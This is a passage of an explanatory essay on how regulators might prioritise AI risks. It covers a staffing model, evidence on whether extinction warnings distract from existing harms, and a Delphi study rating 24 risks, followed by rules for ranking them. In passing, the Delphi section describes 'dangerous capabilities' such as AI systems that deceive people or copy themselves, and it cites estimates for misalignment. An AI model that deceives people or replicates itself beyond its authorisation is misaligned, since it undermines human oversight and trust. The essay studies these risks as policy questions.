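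Now suppose each area first needs 20 staff to build expertise by learning the subject, writing tests and setting up secure computers, none of which yet reduces harm. Covering only the top risk leaves 80 people to work on reducing harm, and the benefit is 26.8. Covering two risks leaves 60, and the best split, about 42 and 18, gives a benefit of 27.9. Covering all three leaves 40, and the benefit drops to 23.7.

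The table gives the best result for each number of areas. In the last column, the regulator can reuse much of what it built for the first area, such as its legal team and reporting system, so each later area takes up only five staff.

| Areas covered | No set-up cost | 20 staff absorbed per area | 20 for the first area, 5 for each later one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30.0 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| Two | 36.1 | 27.9 | 31.2 |
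| Three | 37.4 | 23.7 | 31.3 |

Diminishing returns favour spreading staff across risks, while the fixed set-up work for each risk favours choosing a few. With 100 staff and these weights, the regulator should cover all three risks if set-up takes up to about six people per area, two risks if it takes between about six and 23, and one if it takes more. The last column shows that covering three areas is as good as covering two when most of the set-up work carries over, which is why shared measures matter so much to people who favour breadth.

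The best number of risks to cover also depends on the regulator's size. If each area takes up 20 staff, a regulator with fewer than 85 people does best with one risk, and covering all three becomes worthwhile only above 320. A small country may therefore be right to choose one or two risks even if a large one is right to cover them all. An international declaration with the same long list of risks for every government to address may not suit small countries.

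### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that work on one risk has no effect on the others. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues from complex systems theory that regulation often moves harm elsewhere instead of removing it. Suppose a regulator examines software that decides loan applications but ignores software that chooses who sees loan advertisements. A lender could stop rejecting people from a poor district by never showing them the offer. The regulator would record fewer unfair rejections, but the same people would still go without loans.

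If neglecting any risk cuts the benefit of work on the others by a fifth, covering two areas yields 22.3 instead of 27.9, and covering all three, which yields 23.7, becomes the best choice. But if preventing cyberattacks would also reduce fraud and protect hospitals, the regulator should put more staff on cyberattacks than the model implies.

The weights are also uncertain. Suppose the regulator has them reversed, and the risk it weighted 3 deserves a 1. With no set-up costs, the split it thought best would then yield 26.7 instead of 37.4, and putting everyone on the risk it ranked first would yield only 10. An equal split would still yield 34.6. It therefore protects against wrong weights, and the loss is fairly small if the weights are right, at 2.8 less than the best split.

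This insurance sacrifices more benefit when each area needs staff for set-up. If set-up takes 20 staff per area and the weights are right, covering three areas instead of two reduces the benefit by more than four units. If the regulator knows so little that it can only give each risk the average weight of 2, covering either two or three areas yields a benefit of 21.9. Not knowing the weights is therefore a good reason to avoid putting all the staff on one risk, but it doesn't always justify covering every risk.

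The model also treats all benefits as interchangeable, so it cannot represent a duty owed to a particular person. Suppose the lowest-weighted risk is wrongful refusal of welfare payments, and the law entitles each applicant to an appeal. The regulator needs 20 people to set up that work and five to hear the cases. It then does best by assigning the other 75 to the top risk, which leaves no staff for the second. The total benefit is 24.5, compared with the 27.9 it could achieve by ignoring the appeals. A regulator persuaded by the argument from rights would accept the lower total and use the model only to allocate its remaining staff.

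Finally, the model has only one regulator, whereas a country can cover many risks through several bodies that each concentrate on a few. A privacy authority, for example, already understands data protection, so it has done much of the preparation it needs. Just Security favours a similar approach, with different groups working on different problems at the same time. Governments would lead on bias, privacy and the treatment of workers, while AI researchers would do most of the technical work on controlling advanced systems.

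When specialists divide the work, they use separate definitions and methods, and harms can build up in the gaps between them. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem" and proposes that bodies in each sector monitor their own field and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh would reserve central oversight for the most advanced AI, where one failure could spread too quickly for separate agencies to respond. The sector bodies would still need a small team to read their reports together, because the privacy authority, the police and the election office might each see only a minor problem when all three are seeing parts of the same campaign.

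## Does attention to one risk take it from another?

In the model of a regulator with 100 staff, anyone who moved to one risk stopped working on another. Critics who call extinction a distraction usually think that talk of it also takes public concern, news coverage and lawmakers' time away from the harms AI already causes. This claim is called the distraction hypothesis, and it can be true for some of these resources but not others.

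### The argument in premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gathered versions of the argument from editorials, blogs and interviews, and rebuilt it roughly as follows:

1. Talk of extinction from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
   - (b) technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
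   - (c) AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
   - (d) political leaders aim their legislation at AI that may exist later.
2. If talk of extinction has these effects, it distracts from dealing with existing harms.
3. Therefore, talk of extinction distracts from dealing with existing harms.

Testing the first premise means finding out, for each effect, whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it takes attention or resources from existing harms. Swoboda and colleagues think most of the evidence fails one of these tests. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction. Executives also dominated policy debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down, so their influence on AI policy need not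 come from talk of extinction. Google's chief executive publicly called biased images from the company's Gemini model unacceptable, which a company would not do if it wanted people to think only about the future. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

The California example is weaker than it looks. Legislators spent time on the bill Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows what else they might have passed in that time. The laws he signed show that California kept addressing existing harms, but not that it did as much about them as it would have without the vetoed bill. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, so the choice of examples may not be neutral.

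The second premise rests on the factual assumption that existing harms and extinction draw on the same limited supply of attention. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention to one AI risk can increase attention to others. They concede that some distraction is possible, because people worried about different risks may want different work done. Someone worried about discrimination might want developers to remove biased material from their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that work does nothing to prevent extinction.

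Calling a shift of attention a "distraction" also implies that the shift was a mistake, and no experiment can test that judgement. A man who leaves a dripping tap to put out a kitchen fire has moved his attention, but nobody would call him distracted. Someone who thinks extinction is likely will say the same about a government that moves staff to work on preventing it. Researchers can find out whether attention moved, and from what, but whether it should have moved depends on how large the two risks are.

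### What extinction headlines did to readers

Public concern is the easiest of these resources to study. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) describe three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose ones afterwards to fit the results.

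Each study divided participants into four main groups. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about existing harms such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, a measure the researchers called capability. The researchers later suspected that participants were confusing how probable a problem was with how bad it would be. In Study 2, participants therefore gave separate ratings for how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

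The table gives the change in ratings among people who read the extinction headlines. Because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, a few were bound to look true by chance. The adjusted P value allows for this, and researchers usually call a result significant only if that value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
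| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existing harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of existing harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of existing harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In Study 1 they also made people think AI more capable of causing existing harms, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted them from those harms. That effect was smaller in Study 3 and not significant.

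One result does support the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of existing harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted P value was just above the usual threshold for significance. In Study 3, the rating rose by 0.11. Judging by the P value reported for that rise, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small loss of concern is therefore still possible, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with Study 3.

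Participants thought AI was much more likely to cause existing harms than a catastrophe, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is surprising if a catastrophe could end humanity. The rating scale may partly explain this, since someone who gives mass unemployment a 9 can rate a worse outcome only one point higher.

Rating harms also doesn't require participants to choose between them. Someone can give both discrimination and extinction a 9, but a minister with time for only one bill has to pick. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks or sign a petition, but they based their published conclusion about distraction on the ratings. They also tested for distraction in only one direction, so their study doesn't show whether stories about deepfakes draw concern away from extinction.

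The experiments also don't show what months of such headlines would do, because participants read only five of them in a single survey. Every group, including the control group, had already lived through the extinction warnings of 2023. If those warnings had lowered concern about existing harms, they would have lowered it in every group, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the effect. To settle whether attention to one risk reduces public concern about another, researchers would need to follow the same people for a year or more, vary the news they receive, and ask them to divide a fixed budget between AI risks instead of rating each one.

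Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Arvind Narayanan, who in 2023 had questioned whether extinction risk was urgent, welcomed the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individuals' opinions, which the experiments measured, from the competition between groups that lobby governments. He thought distraction had not occurred there either, but the experiments give no evidence on that.

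### Concern that does not lead to action

People can become more worried about extinction without doing anything about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

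Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, which suggests that people do not reject every message about a catastrophe. They may respond better to a catastrophe they can picture.

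This method ranks messages but doesn't measure how persuasive each one is, so an extinction message could persuade many people and still come last. Each theme also had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than contacting a representative. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the remedy, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

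Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the failure of extinction messages: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves ever faster feels unreal, and they engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested any of these explanations on messages about AI. Their internet search data are consistent with the messages' failure. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

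Arguments about extinction can still persuade people who come to hear them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a book talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if developers build advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. But these people had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than most, and agreeing with a speaker doesn't mean they would join a campaign. By contrast, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on how to talk about AI risk, reports that American towns have had to move public meetings about data centres outdoors to fit everyone in.

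Polls conflict on whether years of warnings have changed public concern. Trippenbach and colleagues report that the share of people worried about losing control of AI has held steady at about 60%, citing the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, among other sources. The essay, citing a survey by the same foundation, reports a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Neither set of figures is good evidence of a trend until someone reconciles them.

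If warnings about extinction have little effect on the public, they can't distract it much from other risks, but they might still distract governments. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public does not rank an issue highly, policy depends mainly on elites and institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take extinction from AI seriously. The money helped create a supply of people who went on to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. A survey of the public would not detect any distraction that happened this way.

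Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to prevent catastrophes, hope that attention to one risk will help with another. They would campaign on jobs and children, then press for rules that apply more widely, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that such a campaign could win only age limits for chatbots. One could check whether most laws passed after the chatbot suicides contain general testing duties or only age limits. General testing duties would mean that concern about existing harms has also helped to prevent catastrophe.

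### News coverage and grants

News coverage is less strictly limited than staff time. A website has room for any number of articles, but an editor has only so many reporters who understand AI. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 stories a month about AI, of which four concern extinction and 16 concern existing harms. After a public warning by famous scientists, it runs 40, of which 16 concern extinction. Stories on existing harms fall from 80% of the total to 60%, but their number rises from 16 to 24. The extra stories take space from subjects other than AI.

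Concern about extinction may have taken some attention from AI's existing harms in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely on evidence that Grunewald collected that year, just after this concern had surged. Google searches related to AI ethics, a field that mainly studies existing harms, had grown or held steady. But ChatGPT had increased every kind of interest in AI, so searches about ethics might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

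Grunewald also found that organisations working on existing harms were still receiving grants. In 2021, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so the 2023 grant may be weak evidence of how they reacted to the warnings of that spring.

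A better test of news coverage would count how many stories individual reporters wrote about AI fraud and discrimination in the months before and after a prominent warning. Researchers could then compare reporters whose outlets covered the warning heavily with those whose outlets barely covered it. If only the first group wrote fewer of these stories afterward, the warning probably displaced them. For grants, researchers would need to know what the donors would have funded otherwise. A million-dollar grant for research on extinction takes money from work on existing AI harms if the donor would have spent it on audits of hiring software, but not if it would have gone to malaria research.

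### Laws, committees and staff

The stronger version of the distraction hypothesis concerns institutions. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that stories about AI risk constrain what governments decide and which futures they prioritise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, cites a similar argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review notes that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi leave this question open. An official can remain just as worried about fraud and still neglect it if all the papers on her desk are about something else.

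The early record is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, which suggests that concern about extinction had not yet pushed existing harms off the agenda. But at the Bletchley summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues think it is natural for an international meeting to focus on global dangers, as climate summits focus on warming rather than habitat loss. That may explain the summit's agenda, but fraud also crosses borders, and ministers could not discuss it in the same sessions.

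More recently, the MIT AI Risk Initiative mapped about 1,000 laws, proposals and other documents on AI, most of them American, much as Hung and colleagues had mapped federal ones. Many documents in its March 2026 snapshot again covered security weaknesses, and few covered centralised power. Failures of governance, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency were also among the most common subjects. The welfare of AI systems, interactions between AI agents, loss of economic and cultural value, and environmental harm were also among the least common. One edition of the project, the *AI Governance Map*, notes a lack of emphasis on frontier systems, the advanced models that most extinction warnings are about.

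If fear of extinction dominated lawmaking, privacy would probably not rank near the top, and frontier systems would probably be covered more often. Some harms to workers and the environment do get little coverage, but the researchers suggest this is because lawmakers write most about problems for which they already have legal concepts. The language models that classified the documents also tend to score them too highly when they contain governance vocabulary, which may be why governance failures rank so high. More importantly, data from a single point in time cannot show whether work on any risk fell as work on another rose.

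It is also possible that neither group of risks has gained much. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored 21 laws, policies and other instruments against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for measures with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Economic and social risks scored close to zero, while the best coverage of risks from frontier systems came from companies' own policies. One person assigned the scores, and someone else might score differently. If they are roughly right, people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction have both lost out to those who want few binding rules, whom *The Stories We Govern By* treats as a third camp.

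When agencies and parliaments turn to one risk, they inevitably take some attention from others, but their staff and time are fixed only in the short run. Suppose 50 people at an agency work on existing harms, and a minister moves ten of them to testing new models. If the test results alarm parliament and it later funds 20 more posts, which the agency divides equally, 50 people will again work on existing harms and 20 will work on testing. The victims of existing harms still lose ten people's work until the new posts are filled, and they lose it permanently if parliament funds no new posts.

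Researchers could use agencies' records to measure whether attention to one risk takes it from another. They would compare the hours staff spent on each risk before and after the agency took on a new duty, both at agencies that received money for the duty and at agencies that did not. If fraud cases fell only at the unfunded agencies, that would suggest the cause was the budget rather than the new subject. For parliaments, researchers would have to look at which bills were waiting when a bill on extinction took up committee time. If the bill that missed its turn was about fisheries, the extinction bill did not take time from AI fraud.

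## Can unlike risks be ranked on one scale?

Whether an agency is right to move staff from fraud to testing new models depends partly on which risk is worse. In June 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which attempts to compare 24 AI risks on one scale. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers.

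### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The experts came from 37 countries and answered in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the researchers showed them charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons people had written. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated lack of transparency but only 34 rated environmental harm.

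For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how likely each level of harm was by September 2030. An expert might give 15 points to "catastrophic" and spread the other 85 over the lower levels. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

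The researchers described each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
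| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The researchers calculated each risk's mean severity by multiplying each severity level by the probability that experts gave it and adding the results. The next table shows the five risks with the highest means under business as usual. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives the chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations.

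| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse or from the system itself. "Competitive dynamics" means races in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

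The intervals show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. A panel that shared one mistaken belief could produce a very narrow interval around a wrong average.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The researchers warn against drawing such a conclusion, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and the researchers never asked the experts for a combined figure.

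### A different question gives a different order

The five mean severities are within 0.05 points of each other, and the top three are tied. Ranking by the chance of catastrophe breaks the tie and moves power centralisation (18.0%) above competitive dynamics (16.6%). But these two risks' intervals overlap almost completely, so another panel could easily reverse their order.

AI misalignment had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, which is higher than the figure for false information. But false information is in the top five by mean severity, and misalignment is not. Two summaries of the study can therefore differ and both be correct. The study's main table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity, while Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) introduced its five by their probability of catastrophe.

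The two measures differ because averaging severity levels hides the extremes. Suppose experts give one risk a 20% chance of being catastrophic, 30% severe, 30% substantial and 20% minor. Its mean severity is 3.5. A second risk with a 50% chance of being severe and a 50% chance of being substantial has the same mean, even though it has no chance of being catastrophic.

If a catastrophic outcome means a million deaths, a severe one 10,000, a substantial one ten and a minor one none, the first risk has about 203,000 expected deaths and the second about 5,000. A regulator who read mean severity as a measure of expected harm would treat the two risks as equal, although the first is about 40 times as large. Each step up the scale adds only one point to the score being averaged, even when it multiplies the deaths by 100 or 1,000.

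Pragmatic mitigations change the order again. They cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by ten percentage points, to 7%, and from power centralisation by only seven, to 11%. A regulator might choose competitive dynamics if it wants the risk that responds best to effort, but would choose power centralisation if it wants the one that would remain after reasonable efforts by everyone. An expert quoted by MIT called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

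These reductions are hard to interpret. The researchers described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. One might have pictured voluntary safety tests, and another a licensing law. They also point out that a higher starting figure has more room to fall, and that work on some risks may already have begun. The scenario also assumes that companies and governments make sensible efforts, which is a particular problem for competitive dynamics, since a race is dangerous largely because it discourages those efforts. The fall to 7% may mostly show that a race would be less dangerous if the competitors behaved better.

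The researchers also asked all 272 experts which of the 24 risks concerned them most, allowing each to choose up to three. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation at 23.5% and deliberate disinformation at 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities, which had tied for first on severity, tied for fourth.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only 20th by severity. The researchers suggest that experts choosing outside their own fields may have picked whatever was most prominent, or may have cared about something the severity scale did not capture. The second explanation is plausible here because the study defines overreliance to include emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the scale's ten kinds of harm is psychological or social in that sense.

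### What the severity scale treats as equal

Ranking deaths and harm to elections on one scale requires deciding how much of one is as bad as a given amount of the other. On this scale, election interference is a "minor" harm, level with a financial loss of between $10,000 and $1 million. That comparison would surprise many voters. The researchers borrowed most of their scale from existing frameworks and tested it on six experts, and they acknowledge that examples at the same level may not be equally bad. They suggest, for instance, that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

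The thresholds for money and lives do not match well either. The lower limits for catastrophe, a million deaths and $100 billion, imply a value of $100,000 per life, whereas the American agencies that Jones cites use about $10 million. At that value, a million deaths equals a loss of $10 trillion. An expert thinking mainly about money could therefore call a risk catastrophic at a hundredth of the damage that an expert thinking about deaths would require.

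The researchers first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already do more damage than that every year. The change left a gap, so a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". They accept that small changes to the examples could move some risks across the 10% line.

The scale also measures some harms by the number of people affected rather than by what happens to each of them. For civil rights, level 1 covers only minor inconveniences, and level 2 begins with serious restrictions on thousands of people. The reported arrest of Robert Dillon after a false facial recognition match fits neither level. AlgorithmWatch complains that calculations based on deaths leave out such cases. This applies less to this study than to most, because the study includes rights, but an arrest like Dillon's would count only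 as part of a much larger total.

The catastrophic level has no upper limit, so it includes both an epidemic that kills two million people and the death of all eight billion. The study had no separate question about extinction, so the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is almost no evidence of how likely extinction is. Someone who believed that AI might cause a $100 billion loss but could never threaten humanity could have given the same answer. The results therefore cannot settle whether regulators should put extinction risk ahead of existing harms.

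Some risks do not fit the scale. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, if they turn out to be sentient, but the ten kinds of harm concerned people, their institutions and the environment. The experts gave this risk low ratings, but the researchers ask readers not to conclude that it is unimportant.

The 24 categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", as the researchers acknowledge. A third category, competitive dynamics, is mainly a cause of harm rather than a kind of harm. If a company rushes out a model and criminals use it to shut down a power grid, the same damage could count under all three. How researchers draw the categories can therefore change the ranking. Splitting weapons and cyberattacks into separate risks would probably have given each a lower chance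 of catastrophe without changing the danger itself.

### Who was on the panel

Among the 211 experts whose region the researchers list, 79% were from North America or Europe, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. This panel is poorly placed to judge how badly exclusion from AI would affect poorer countries. Only nine experts worked for leading AI companies and 12 for governments. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other experts. The researchers invited 826 people by email or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey.

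A different group of specialists rated each risk, so the ranking may partly reflect differences between the groups. If people who study cyberattacks are more pessimistic by temperament than people who study discrimination, cyberattacks will rank higher even if the risks are equally severe. The researchers note that experts may be especially concerned about their own fields. If every expert exaggerated by the same amount, the percentages would be too high but the order would still be right. Asking a smaller mixed group to rate all 24 risks would have shown how much the differences between groups matter, although some members would have known little about some of the risks.

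The experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the catastrophic level. They can use past cybercrime to estimate future cybercrime, but they have no comparable record for misalignment. Seeing each other's reasons can correct a misunderstanding about a definition, but the experts would still lack that evidence.

### What forecasters and voters say

Forecasting tournaments ask people for probabilities of defined events, and often include "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The Delphi researchers cite several such results, which seem at first to contradict their own:

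| Source | Event | Period | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, from one AI risk | To 2030 | 12.8–21.5% for the top five |
| Tournaments that the Delphi researchers cite | A catastrophe, defined in one tournament as 800 million deaths | To 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in 2023 | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |

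The highest figure in the first row is about 60 times the highest in the second, but the two groups were estimating different things. A financial loss with no deaths could meet the Delphi definition, whereas the tournament's definition required deaths on a scale no war has reached. The choice of period matters just as much, since a 3% chance of extinction between 2023 and 2100 comes to about 0.3% by 2030 if spread evenly over those years.

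The Delphi researchers describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", and cite a question on the platform Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is only weak support, because the question's threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than theirs. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten also cannot help a regulator choose between risks estimated at 16.6% and 18.0%.

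Specialists also tend to give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The researchers chose specialists anyway, because generalists would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a good reason to ask specialists to rank the risks and superforecasters to estimate their probabilities. But superforecasters' good record on elections and wars over a year or two does not show that they can forecast extinction over a century.

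Members of the public have also rated AI risks, though not as probabilities. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts to give separate ratings for the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, from privacy problems to the collapse of civilisation. Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both measures, but both groups considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and much more damaging.

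Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments should balance their efforts across all classes of risk instead of favouring either near-term or long-term ones, but their ratings do not establish this. A risk that is less likely but more damaging than another could have higher or lower expected harm, and ratings cannot show which unless each point on the scale stands for a known probability or amount of damage. Participants also did not say which risk they would address first.

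Rating likelihood and impact separately is still useful because it shows what people disagree about. The researchers point out that a dispute about likelihood calls for studying a risk's causes, while a dispute about impact calls for studying what happens after the risk occurs. American voters differed most clearly from experts on misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, which voters rated as both more likely and more damaging than experts did.

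This survey recruited experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, so they knew how AI works but not necessarily how a financial crisis or a war begins. Only 1.5% of the about 8,000 people invited took part. The paper also predates the attacks by AI agents in 2026, which may have changed what both groups think.

### Five rules for turning ratings into priorities

Even with perfect estimates of each risk, a regulator would still need a rule for deciding which to address first, and every such rule involves a judgement about what matters.

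Suppose a regulator faces three risks over the next five years and has somehow agreed on a common unit of harm. The numbers are invented:

| | Voice-cloning fraud | Foreign supplier withdraws its AI | AI-assisted epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 100% | 30% | 0.01% |
| Harm if it happens | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Expected harm | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Share one team could prevent | 30% | 4% | 20% |
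| Harm prevented | 300 | 60 | 100 |

Ranking risks by **expected harm**, which is probability multiplied by severity, puts the supplier first, fraud second and the epidemic last. The case for putting extinction first uses the same rule. The rule treats a certain loss of 1,000 units and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million as equally bad. It also ignores who suffers, so a loss spread over everyone counts the same as an equal loss borne entirely by the poor. Someone who thinks governments should take special care to avoid disasters, or to protect the worst off, will reject one of these judgements.

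According to the Delphi researchers, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by expected harm and divide their effort in proportion. In this example, half the effort would go to the supplier problem, where the team can prevent the least harm. A large risk justifies looking for ways to reduce it, but until someone finds one, its size is a poor guide to how many staff to assign.

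**Worst case first.** A regulator that ranks risks by the worst thing that could happen would address the epidemic first, then the supplier, then fraud. It would not have to choose between probabilities that nobody can verify, which is attractive when estimates for extinction differ by a factor of 100. The rule rests on the judgement that avoiding the worst outcome matters more than preventing any amount of ordinary harm. Few people accept this without limits, because it invites Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous harm outweighs everything else. The regulator therefore has to decide how improbable a disaster must be before it can be ignored, and applying that threshold requires the same disputed probabilities.

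The rule also requires a scale that distinguishes one disaster from another. In the Delphi study, all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations. A regulator that ranked them only by the worst level they could reach would rank them all equally.

**Urgency.** In its November 2026 report on frontier AI, the World Internet Conference sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how much time is left to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. The report gives no numerical thresholds for either. Fraud comes first by urgency alone because it is already happening. The supplier would come second if the government were about to sign a ten-year contract.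 The epidemic would come last if no model could yet help to cause one.

The order of the risks could change suddenly. If a developer announced that it would release a model with advanced biological skills next month, regulators would have very little time to intervene, even though no harm had occurred yet. The three parts of urgency would conflict, and the report does not explain which should take priority. Its separate measure of consequences helps, because the report recommends testing before release when harm is both urgent and hard to reverse.

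The rule favours people who will suffer soon over people who will suffer later, and it rests on the assumption that slow harms can wait. The report would monitor employment over the long term as one of these slow changes, yet it cites Bank of Korea research that found employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of that decline, though the bank could not isolate AI's effect. Four years is a long time for a graduate looking for a first job, even if the change may be gradual for the economy as a whole.

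**Tractability.** Ranking by the harm that one team could prevent puts fraud first, with 300 units, then the epidemic, with 100, and then the supplier problem, which came first by expected harm, with 60. This rule makes the best use of a fixed budget, provided the regulator knows what its team can achieve. But people whose problems are expensive to solve get less help, even if they are worse off. A regulator might prevent more fraud by protecting people who use banking apps than by reaching elderly people who live alone, and some would think that unfair.

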